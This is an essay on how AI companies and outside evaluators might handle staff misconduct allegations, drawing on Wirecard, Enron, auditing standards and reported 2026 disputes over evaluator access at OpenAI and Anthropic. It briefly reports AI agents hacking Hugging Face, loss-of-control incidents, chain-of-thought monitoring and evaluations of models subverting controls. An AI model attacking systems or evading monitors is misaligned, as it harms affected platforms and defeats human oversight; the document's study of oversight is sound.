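An auditor with a legal right to inspect a company's books may still fail to resolve a warning. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after its auditor, EY, refused to sign its accounts because nobody could show that €1.9 billion of its cash existed. Later that year, the Financial Times reported that an EY employee had warned the firm in 2016 that senior Wirecard managers might have committed fraud and that one of them had tried to bribe an auditor.

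EY's forensic specialists began investigating the warning, but Wirecard's management ended the investigation before they had finished. EY then continued to approve the company's accounts, including those for 2018. EY has described the fraud as elaborate and designed to deceive auditors.

EY was formally independent and had more expertise in financial fraud than AI evaluators have in investigating misconduct, but it still let the client decide when the investigation was over. A rule like section 10A might not have solved this, because the duty to report to the board and then the regulator begins only after the auditor has reached its conclusions. An AI equivalent should also require a report to the public authority when a company stops an investigation or withholds evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose a related rule that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses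 access without adequate justification.

Wirecard suggests that reporting an allegation to an auditor doesn't ensure that it will be resolved, though it is a single case, and warnings that auditors handle well rarely become famous. Someone other than the accused managers should track the allegation until the auditor has either answered it or explained why it can't.

### Objections and replies

The company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that pursues an allegation against the chief executive may lose next year's contract. Section 10A reduces this pressure at listed companies by having independent directors appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. It also bars the auditor from selling the client certain other services, including legal services and outsourced internal audit, and requires the partner in charge to step aside after five years.

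AI companies could adopt the same rules, but their auditors would find it harder to avoid depending on a few clients. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditing often treats a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. An auditor that worked only for six frontier AI companies, each paying the same, would get 16.7% of its fees from each. The money could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. There is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, and Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend one.

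Companies worry more about trade secrets. An evaluator that works for several competitors could leak a training method by accident, and a hostile government might find the evaluator easier to break into than the developer. But many allegations can be investigated without access to such sensitive material. To find out whether a manager deleted test results, an investigator needs access logs, messages, interviews and perhaps the results themselves, but not the model's weights. When an auditor does need sensitive material, it can work on the company's premises and devices, and the company can divide the material so that no one person sees all of it.

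These precautions protect the company better than they protect the reporter. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors in draft findings. But if the draft repeats a detail that only three people knew, the accused manager may work out who made the report. Outside directors should review the draft first and remove details that identify the source.

Lawyers raise a third objection. In the United States, confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice are normally privileged, which means opponents in a lawsuit can't demand them. If the company gives its law firm's investigation report to an outside auditor, it usually loses that privilege. A company that expects lawsuits may therefore tell the auditor as little as possible.

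Privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so the company can give the auditor the original logs and let it interview witnesses without handing over its lawyers' advice. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), a federal appeals court held that a company kept the separate protection for documents prepared for litigation even after showing them to its independent auditor. Other courts may treat an AI evaluator differently, so before any allegation arrives, the company should agree with its lawyers on what it will share.

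The objection that matters most to an employee is that the law may not protect her if she reports to a private recipient. The replies above don't help an engineer who loses her job after sending test results to an evaluator. Until the law changes, she should report to someone to whom disclosures are legally protected, and the company should bring in the auditor, unless it has already hired the auditor to run its channel.

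If legislators decide to protect reports to approved auditors, they will need a list of those auditors. DLA Piper describes a discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large frontier developers. A whistleblower statute could refer to the licensed organisations, but the other objections would remain. Licensed auditors would still need a duty to pass serious allegations to a public authority.

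### Which allegations should reach an auditor

For most allegations, an external auditor should become involved after a protected report has been made, and should not replace the people who can act on that report. How soon the auditor becomes involved depends on whether the allegation affects what the auditor has certified and whether the accused control the internal investigation. The table gives a recommended route for each type of allegation. An employee considering a report to a public authority should first ask an independent lawyer whether the law protects her.

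| Allegation | Where the report should go first | Who should investigate | What the external auditor should do | When a public authority should hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment or discrimination | Compliance or HR, avoiding anyone accused | Trained HR investigators or an outside lawyer | Check later that the company handled a sample of cases properly | If the law may have been broken or the company fails to act |
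| False accounts or fraud against investors | The audit committee's complaint channel | Forensic accountants or a law firm | The financial auditor should hear at once and reconsider the accounts | At once, if investors may be at risk |
| An employee copied restricted model files | Security or Compliance | Security investigators | Hear if the files left the company or controls failed, then test the repair | At once, if stolen weights could cause serious harm |
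| A team skipped a required safety test | Compliance or internal audit | Internal audit with technical experts | Hear before release and check the missing test | If the company releases the model anyway or conceals the breach |
| Someone gave an evaluator false results | A board committee of outside directors | A law firm with separate technical experts | The deceived evaluator should hear at once, give evidence and review its conclusions | If the company misled the public or a regulator |
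| A lawful release is too dangerous | The company's safety review, with a route to the board | Usually nobody, because the question is one of judgment | Give the board a second opinion before release | Before release, if the danger is severe and the board won't wait |
| The chief executive, general counsel or head of Compliance is responsible | Outside directors | An outside firm that those directors choose | Hear at once and check that the investigation is independent | At once, if those directors can't act independently |
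| The external auditor ignored evidence or has a conflict of interest | The audit committee | A different firm | Take no part except to answer questions | At once, if a public body oversees the auditor |

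## What has happened when staff have worked with outside evaluators?

Employees of frontier AI companies talk to outside evaluators mostly because the evaluators need help understanding things such as what a log records or why a safeguard failed. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, including a researcher whose job was to provide this help, and a public dispute began over what staff may tell evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced terms for evaluators who work inside their offices. The reported terms include no procedure for handling a misconduct allegation that an evaluator receives.

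### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a later Journal investigation reprinted in the Hindustan Times. Two projects had brought the researchers into contact with outsiders.

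One example was a campaign to keep AI reasoning readable. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In summer 2026, some AI company staff discussed efforts to build models that reason for longer but write down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

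The other was METR's inquiry into a July attack in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI put Korbak on the team that worked with METR, and METR contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

The dispute then developed as follows:

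- On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking.
- Within weeks, OpenAI announced internally that it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their Signal messages to disappear.
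- A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.
- On 8 October, they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee.
- On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders replied in public.

In the reply, which The Indian Express (2026) reprinted, the research leaders accused the three of having "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described in their letter. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details of the breach, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

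Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. NPR reported a similar account from Balesni in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

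Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, which was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier. She also says that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately and told nobody what it contained. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

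| Point | OpenAI | The researchers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak's job included working with METR | Named him to the team | Korbak was the main technical contact | Undisputed |
| Staff used Signal to talk to Greenblatt | Had not approved Signal, but its use was not the sole reason for the dismissals | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice | Use undisputed, importance disputed |
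| The three mishandled sensitive information | Yes | They never shared confidential information with anyone outside | Disputed |
| OpenAI dismissed them because of their safety work | No | Korbak and Balesni believe so | Disputed |
| What information was involved | Has not disclosed it | Never received a written explanation | Unknown to the public |
| What the further breach of trust was | Has not disclosed it | Have not identified one | Unknown to the public |

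Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A leak to the press gave OpenAI a reason to question people who had been in touch with Greenblatt, whatever their views on safety. But all three had also been pressing the company on safety, and an employer looking for a pretext could use a leak investigation. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. If the disappearing messages no longer exist, they can't show whether anyone leaked.

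In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observed that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers. The people he quotes had no more access to the evidence than he did.

If any of the three sued under California's SB 53, a court could require more evidence from OpenAI than the company has given the public. Their safety work might make them covered employees, but their conversations with Greenblatt would not count as protected reports. Balesni's conversation with a senior executive might count, if the executive had authority over him and Balesni had reasonable cause to believe that unreadable models posed a danger the statute covers.

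California sued OpenAI in the week of 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development above safety. As ITPro describes it, the suit concerns those incidents and the company's culture, not the three dismissals.

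### The missing rule on contact with evaluators

OpenAI's published policy doesn't tell staff who can authorise contact with an evaluator. OpenAI may have more detailed unpublished rules, but if so, they did not prevent a dispute with the employee whose job was to talk to METR. Korbak now wants companies to write clear rules on how staff can interact with auditors. The three researchers call "well-defined internal procedures" for this work an essential safety mechanism in their letter.

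Such a rule would have to settle what staff may tell an evaluator, how they may tell it, and who decides in doubtful cases. Greenblatt's position shows why this is difficult. He was chief scientist at Redwood and a contractor for METR, and he had written a proposal that OpenAI staff were debating. An employee could have permission to discuss the proposal with him but not the Hugging Face logs, or to discuss both but not the design of OpenAI's next model. If two people discuss all of these in one Signal chat that deletes itself, neither can later prove what they did and did not share.

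A company could prevent much of this confusion with a page of instructions. The page could list what staff may share by default, such as test results and incident logs, and what they may not, such as model weights and customer data. The company could also provide an approved channel that saves messages, and name someone outside the research team to answer questions in writing within a day or two. An employee who followed a written answer would have a defence if someone later accused her of a leak.

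Keeping a record protects an employee who is doing her assigned work, but it could expose one who wants to report her manager. The company therefore also needs a channel that managers can't read, with limits on what staff may send through it. OpenAI's objection to Signal is reasonable for routine work with METR, but it leaves employees with no private way to speak to an evaluator if there is no confidential alternative.

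Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. OpenAI's research leaders replied that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. Both statements could be true, because people with an assigned project may carry on as before while others decide not to start a conversation. Korbak's evidence is second-hand, and OpenAI has published no staff survey on the question.

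### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Two weeks after news of the dismissals, Anthropic announced a much more open arrangement. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". This makes METR an embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator whose staff work inside the company with access close to that of employees.

According to a Reuters report on CNA, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the models' internal design).

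UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This largely settles what staff may share. An employee who tells METR that her team skipped a safety test is doing what Anthropic has encouraged, and she can assume that she may speak unless the information falls into an excluded category. An OpenAI employee has to find out whether someone has authorised the contact.

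The encouragement is weaker than a legal protection because an employee whose manager punished her for the conversation would have to rely on Anthropic's own promises. Privileged information is also excluded, so if Anthropic's lawyers investigated the skipped test, METR might not see their findings, although it could still examine test records and talk to the team.

METR publishes its own findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information before publication, but only in narrowly defined categories. METR can question a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed, so readers would know that something was missing and whether METR thought the reason was good.

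Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. Both have daily access, but bank inspectors work for a public body with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Reuters reports that experts are concerned that the companies choose their own evaluators.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

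| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions that the evaluator may publicly challenge | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If someone told SecureBio that a manager had falsified a result in that chapter, SecureBio would need Anthropic's approval to publish the allegation. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review.

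The terms with METR seem to have improved during negotiation. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared findings would leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. The fear has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

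METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. The first review appeared five days after Anthropic announced the new access, so it is poor evidence of whether staff speak more freely under the new terms.

### Private interviews and the right to publish

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would let employees say things they might withhold in front of a manager, even when encouraged to speak. An engineer may answer a technical question with her manager present, but she is unlikely to mention in the same meeting that he told her to leave out a bad result.

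METR had worked under tighter limits earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. A company could therefore read an embarrassing finding in its private report and refuse to let METR disclose the confidential evidence for it.

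OpenAI let evaluators from METR and Redwood work on site during a pilot but restricted what they could publish. The pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August, and each organisation sent one researcher, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report published by CNA. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the devices it issued to them never left the premises.

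OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October. METR and Redwood had given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

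There were good reasons for secrecy in a pilot with two visitors that covered a monitoring system whose weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Secrecy would be harder to justify for a finding about how managers behaved, because publishing such a finding would seldom help an attacker.

### OpenAI's contracts of November 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". After the dismissals, OpenAI's research leaders said the company was finalising contracts with the evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

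Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has the most detailed rules on contact with staff. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo announced that six of its people would work within OpenAI for four months to assess whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can suggest employees to speak to, but OpenAI must authorise them.

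*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, via Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that if another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and can seek official statements about things they learn informally.

thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's description of a rule that also limits how it can use the answers. Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This helps prevent an engineer's mistaken memory or speculation from becoming a published finding. But the rule works badly for allegations of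 misconduct, because OpenAI would have to attest to an accusation against its own managers unless Apollo could establish it independently.

Other terms favour Apollo. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, poses a security risk or is intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information or redact findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports, which will list the questions it could not assess.

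Transluce, a non-profit research lab that tests AI models' behaviour, has a six-week pilot with OpenAI starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI pays for computing and provides workspace and devices, but pays Transluce nothing. It also approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its complete, unredacted findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can escalate disputes with OpenAI over access or redactions to executives and the committee, and can raise them with the committee directly if necessary.

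METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings.

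Critics focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none had access to internal Slack. Mowshowitz welcomed the work but said it fell well short of the promise. He noted that none of the assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The three dismissed researchers, who are parties to the dispute, called the terms a retreat. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

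By early December, the critics included one of the evaluators, Apollo. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

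Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell how much of the disagreement is about access and how much is about what the contract means. Researchers at Nightingale predict that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

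Meinke was able to complain while the work was still under way. Apollo had insisted on a right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, and the dispute shows why an evaluator needs that right. But because the right belongs to Apollo, it helps an OpenAI employee who thinks the company is misleading Apollo only if she can reach Apollo safely.

### Could an evaluator act on a misconduct allegation?

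The safety tester who thinks her manager deleted test results may want to tell an outside evaluator who works in her building. What happens next depends on her employer and on which evaluator she approaches.

| Arrangement | Contact with staff | Control over publication | What the evaluator could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | No published rule for staff who bring allegations | Companies approved the disclosure of non-public information | Raise it in the private report to the company |
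| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Some technical staff | A broad summary, with redactions the evaluators couldn't independently disclose | Raise it in the private report to OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | METR publishes, with narrow redactions it can contest | Check internal records and publish a finding |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Authorised staff; others only once OpenAI knows | Apollo publishes, subject to redactions and the attestation rule | Check records within its scope and publish what it can establish independently |
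| Transluce at OpenAI | Researchers who can provide context | Transluce publishes, subject to redactions, but nothing on internal-only models | Include a relevant finding in its unredacted report to the board committee |

At OpenAI, the tester can speak confidentially with Apollo only if she is on the authorised list. Even then, Infobae reports that formal conversations must go on record, so she would need to know who can read the record. Apollo could then look for gaps in the results it has permission to see. If the manager deleted results for a different model, Apollo might have no access to them.

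The tester would be better off at Anthropic. She could tell METR, which could check her account against the company's systems and publish what it found. If the deletion breached Anthropic's safety framework, METR might also be able to file a report through the company's own noncompliance channel. But METR would have no authority over the records or the release. The reported terms set no deadline for telling the board, don't require METR to notify a public authority, and don't guarantee that the tester's name would be kept from her manager.

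Transluce's contract comes closest to giving staff a route past management, because Transluce reports its full findings to a board committee. But its direct access to the committee is meant for disagreements about the conditions of its work. An allegation that someone falsified the evaluations under review would probably be relevant enough to include in the findings, but one about harassment or fraud would not. Even a relevant allegation might not reach the committee until the end of the pilot.

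Companies could close part of this gap without giving evaluators access to more secrets. A contract could require an evaluator that receives a credible allegation to pass it, without the source's name, to a committee of outside directors within, for example, two working days. The committee would have to preserve the relevant records and reply by a fixed date. If it missed that date, the evaluator could publicly state that it had referred a serious matter and received no answer, while keeping the details confidential. The company would also have to let any employee take an allegation to the evaluator without telling a manager first, which OpenAI's terms with Apollo currently prevent.

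## When should an investigation widen from one allegation to the company's governance?

An investigation should widen when the evidence suggests that the same misconduct could happen again after the person responsible has left. The company then has a governance weakness, a fault in how it makes, checks or reports decisions. An investigator who examines only one person will probably miss it. But if the company looks for such a fault after every complaint, it will spend months on trivial cases and put innocent staff under suspicion.

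### The four dimensions of scope

An investigation's scope is the people, period, systems and questions that investigators may examine. Take an engineer who reports that someone altered the result of one safety test, so that a model appeared to refuse dangerous requests more often than it really did. The investigation could be narrow or wide in each dimension:

| Dimension | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
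| People | The colleague who entered the result | Everyone who could edit or approve results, including executives |
| Period | The week of the test | Every release since the company began this kind of testing |
| Systems | The record of that test | All test records, edit logs, messages and release documents |
| Questions | Did someone alter the result? | Why was that possible, who relied on the result, and why did nobody notice? |

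Investigators can widen an inquiry in one dimension without widening it in others. For example, they might check a hundred more records without asking why anyone was able to edit them. The same event can also lead to very different inquiries. METR's work on the July attack on Hugging Face was mainly about how OpenAI's agents behaved, whereas investigators looking at governance would ask who approved the evaluation and its safeguards.

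Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about a whole company drawn from only one part of it. An investigator would make this error by declaring the company's testing reliable because one test record was accurate, or by condemning all of its testing because one record was altered.

### Six triggers for widening

Each of these findings is a reason to widen an investigation, though in different directions:

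- **A senior person ordered, approved or knew of the misconduct.** Investigators should look at that person's other decisions, and someone outside that person's control should oversee the work.
- **Someone overrode a control.** Investigators should find out who else can override it and how often they have done so.
- **The same thing happened more than once.** A shared cause, such as a bonus tied to launch dates, may affect other teams and earlier releases.
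- **Someone gave a warning and it went no further.** The investigation should include everyone who received the warning and what each of them did with it.
- **Someone retaliated against the reporter or a witness.** Investigators should ask who made the decision and what that person wanted to keep hidden.
- **The board or a regulator received false information.** Investigators should trace every report and decision that relied on it.

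Senior involvement and a misinformed board are the most serious signs, because they affect the people who would normally correct the problem. An override of a control is weaker evidence, because many companies let managers bypass controls in an emergency, and an override that the manager recorded and explained at the time may be proper. A claim of retaliation also needs checking, since a manager may have planned the employee's transfer before the employee reported anything.

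Schuett describes a way of dividing up risk management that helps to locate the failure. Research and product teams are responsible for the risks they create, compliance and security teams monitor and challenge them, and internal audit tells the board whether this division works. If a researcher altered a result and the compliance team caught it, the company's checks worked and the investigation can probably stay small. If the compliance team knew and kept quiet, the investigation has to cover that team too, and the team can't lead it.

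### What auditing standards require

Financial auditors have faced this problem for decades. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of public companies in the United States. Under its standard on evaluating audit results, *AS 2810*, an auditor "cannot assume that an instance of error or fraud is an isolated occurrence" and must consider what each misstatement implies about the risk of others.

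The auditor doesn't need to treat every mistake as fraud, but should gather more evidence when a misstatement may be intentional and its effect could be material or is hard to determine. If higher-level managers are involved, even a small misstatement may indicate a more pervasive problem. The auditor should then reassess the risk of fraud, the planned tests and the company's controls. The auditor should also consider whether people colluded, because collusion makes the rest of the evidence less reliable.

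The suspect's rank matters because managers can override controls that appear to be working and direct their staff to help them do it. The PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, warns that several people may give an auditor the same misleading explanation. Three matching interviews are therefore weak evidence if all three witnesses report to the manager under suspicion. Under this standard, the auditor reports any evidence of fraud, however minor, to an appropriate level of management, but reports fraud involving senior managers directly to the audit committee.

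The same standard also gives reasons for caution about widening an investigation quickly. Employees who report fraud may be mistaken or may make a false allegation for reasons the auditor doesn't know, and a missing document may simply be lost.

### The test for a material weakness

Auditors use a separate test to decide whether a company's controls are seriously defective. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* defines a material weakness as one or more control deficiencies that leave a "reasonable possibility" that the company will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. Severity depends on what could go wrong, so a company can have a material weakness before anyone has misstated anything.

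The deficiency may be in a control's design or in its operation. If a company lets researchers edit their own test results without a second person's approval, the control is badly designed. If the rules require that approval but the second person signs without looking, the control is badly operated. Investigators need to know which fault they have found, because the remedies differ. Interviews won't be enough, because the PCAOB doesn't accept inquiry alone as evidence that a control works. Auditors also inspect documents, watch people work and repeat the control themselves.

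Fraud by senior management, whatever the amount, and ineffective oversight by the audit committee are both indicators of a material weakness. If the auditor concludes that the committee's oversight is ineffective, the auditor must tell the full board in writing. If someone restricts the scope of the auditor's work, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

An AI company could adapt the test by asking whether there is a reasonable possibility that it would fail to detect a materially false safety result before release. The answer could be yes even if the engineer is wrong. If investigators find that nobody changed the result she reported, but that 30 people could have changed it without leaving a trace, her colleague is cleared but the company still has a weakness to fix. Investigators therefore need much less evidence to examine a control than to investigate another person.

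### What American prosecutors ask about root causes

Prosecutors look at a company's own investigations when they decide whether to charge it and on what terms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to ask how the company ensured that an investigation was "properly scoped", independent and objective. They also ask whether the investigation identified root causes and lapses in accountability, including among supervisors and senior executives, and how high in the company its findings went.

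A root cause is the reason the misconduct was possible. If a researcher altered a test result, the researcher's dishonesty is only part of the cause. Under the guidance, prosecutors ask which controls failed, whether earlier audits or complaints gave the company a chance to detect the problem, and why it missed that chance. They also ask whether the company considered disciplining managers for poor supervision.

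Some of the questions concern the investigators themselves, such as who sets their pay and bonuses. Others concern evidence, such as whether disappearing messages have impaired the company's internal investigations, which would be a problem for a company whose staff discuss test results in self-deleting chats.

But the guidance accepts that no compliance programme can prevent all crime by employees, so it doesn't treat every offence as a failure of governance. It tells prosecutors to count early detection in the company's favour if the programme caught the misconduct in time to remedy it. According to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, the department's 2026 policy still expects companies to analyse and address root causes.

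### Which of these rules bind an AI company

These auditing standards do not oblige an AI company to widen an investigation of a safety test. The PCAOB's standards bind the auditors of public companies such as Alphabet and Meta, but only in their work on the companies' accounts and the controls behind them. *AU-C 240 Consideration of Fraud in a Financial Statement Audit*, a guide to the equivalent duties in other American audits, describes the PCAOB's material as useful there too, but those audits also concern financial statements.

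The auditing rules could apply to an altered safety result if it affected the accounts, for example because the company owed refunds to customers who had relied on the result. If the auditor then suspected an illegal act and the company was covered by section 10A, the auditor would also have duties under that statute. Otherwise the rules are an analogy, and an outside evaluator such as METR has no duty to follow them.

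The Justice Department wrote its guidance for prosecutors. A company may ignore it, but could then face a heavier penalty if it is criminally charged. The state AI laws apply more directly but have no rule on how broad an investigation must be, so a company could send every update and report that California's SB 53 requires while investigating almost nothing.

### One altered result among 120 records

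Return to the engineer's report. The company holds 120 other records of the same kind of safety test, and the investigator checks a random sample of 20 against the original logs. Suppose 6 of the 120 were altered. The sample leaves out 100 records, so the chance that all 6 are among them is:

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 × 95) ÷ (120 × 119 × 118 × 117 × 116 × 115) ≈ 33%

The investigator has about a one-in-three chance of finding nothing and wrongly concluding that the reported case was isolated. To bring the risk below 5%, she needs to check at least 47 records.

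These figures depend on how many records were altered, which she doesn't know. If only one was altered besides the record in the report, a sample of 47 would miss it 61% of the time, and she would have to check 115 of the 120 to bring that below 5%. With so few records, checking them all makes more sense, especially if software can compare each result with its log.

If checking all 120 records is too slow, she can sample from the ones she suspects most. Suppose one manager approved 30 of them, including all 6 altered ones. A random sample of 20 from those 30 would miss every altered record only about 0.04% of the time. But this works only if her suspicion is right, so she should also sample some records that other managers approved.

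Now suppose she finds a message in which the manager told the researcher to change the result. A larger sample could show how many other results were changed, but several more important things would remain unknown:

- whether the manager acted alone or passed on an instruction from above;
- whether anyone refused or objected, and what happened to them;
- who used the false results to approve a release, and whether the board, an evaluator or a regulator relied on them;
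- why the company's checks failed to catch the change.

Sampling would also become less reliable. If the manager can edit the logs as well as the results, the two may match because he changed both. The investigator needs copies that the manager couldn't alter, such as backups.

The investigation also needs a new overseer once the researcher's manager becomes a suspect. OpenAI's procedure of agreeing the outcome with "the appropriate manager" could work when the suspect is a researcher, but the next manager up may have set the deadline or approved the release. The case should move to outside directors, who can hire a law firm and technical experts who had no part in the original tests. The researcher who made the change may also be more willing to explain it to people who don't report to his manager's manager.

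### Enron's inquiry into Sherron Watkins's warnings

Enron, an American energy company, shows what can happen when the people who commission an inquiry rule out the most important question. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president, wrote anonymously to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, and then met him. She warned that Enron might collapse in a wave of accounting scandals. She was concerned about deals with partnerships run by the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, and about vehicles called Raptors. The Raptors were supposed to protect Enron from losses on its investments but depended on the value of Enron's own shares.

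She asked for an independent investigation and advised against using Vinson & Elkins, Enron's regular law firm, because it had worked on some of the deals. Enron hired the firm anyway, for a preliminary review of whether a fuller investigation was needed. The firm agreed not to second-guess the accounting advice of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, or to analyse each transaction in detail. It interviewed a small group of Enron officers and two Andersen partners.

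On 15 October the law firm reported that the facts didn't justify a wider investigation by independent lawyers and auditors, though it warned that the deals looked bad and could lead to lawsuits. The next day Enron announced about $1 billion in charges and disclosed a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, largely to correct an accounting error involving the Raptors. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. A special committee of the board, led by William Powers, later concluded that the scope and process of the firm's review had largely determined its result.

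Watkins's complaint was about the accounting, so a review that accepted Andersen's view of the accounting could hardly test it. Several triggers for widening were present from the start. The complaint named the chief financial officer, the deals formed a pattern, and Enron's former treasurer had objected to Fastow's conflict of interest in 2000. Enron did not dismiss Watkins, but within days of her meeting with Lay it took advice on the legal risks of doing so from Vinson & Elkins, the same firm that reviewed her allegations. It learned that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers.

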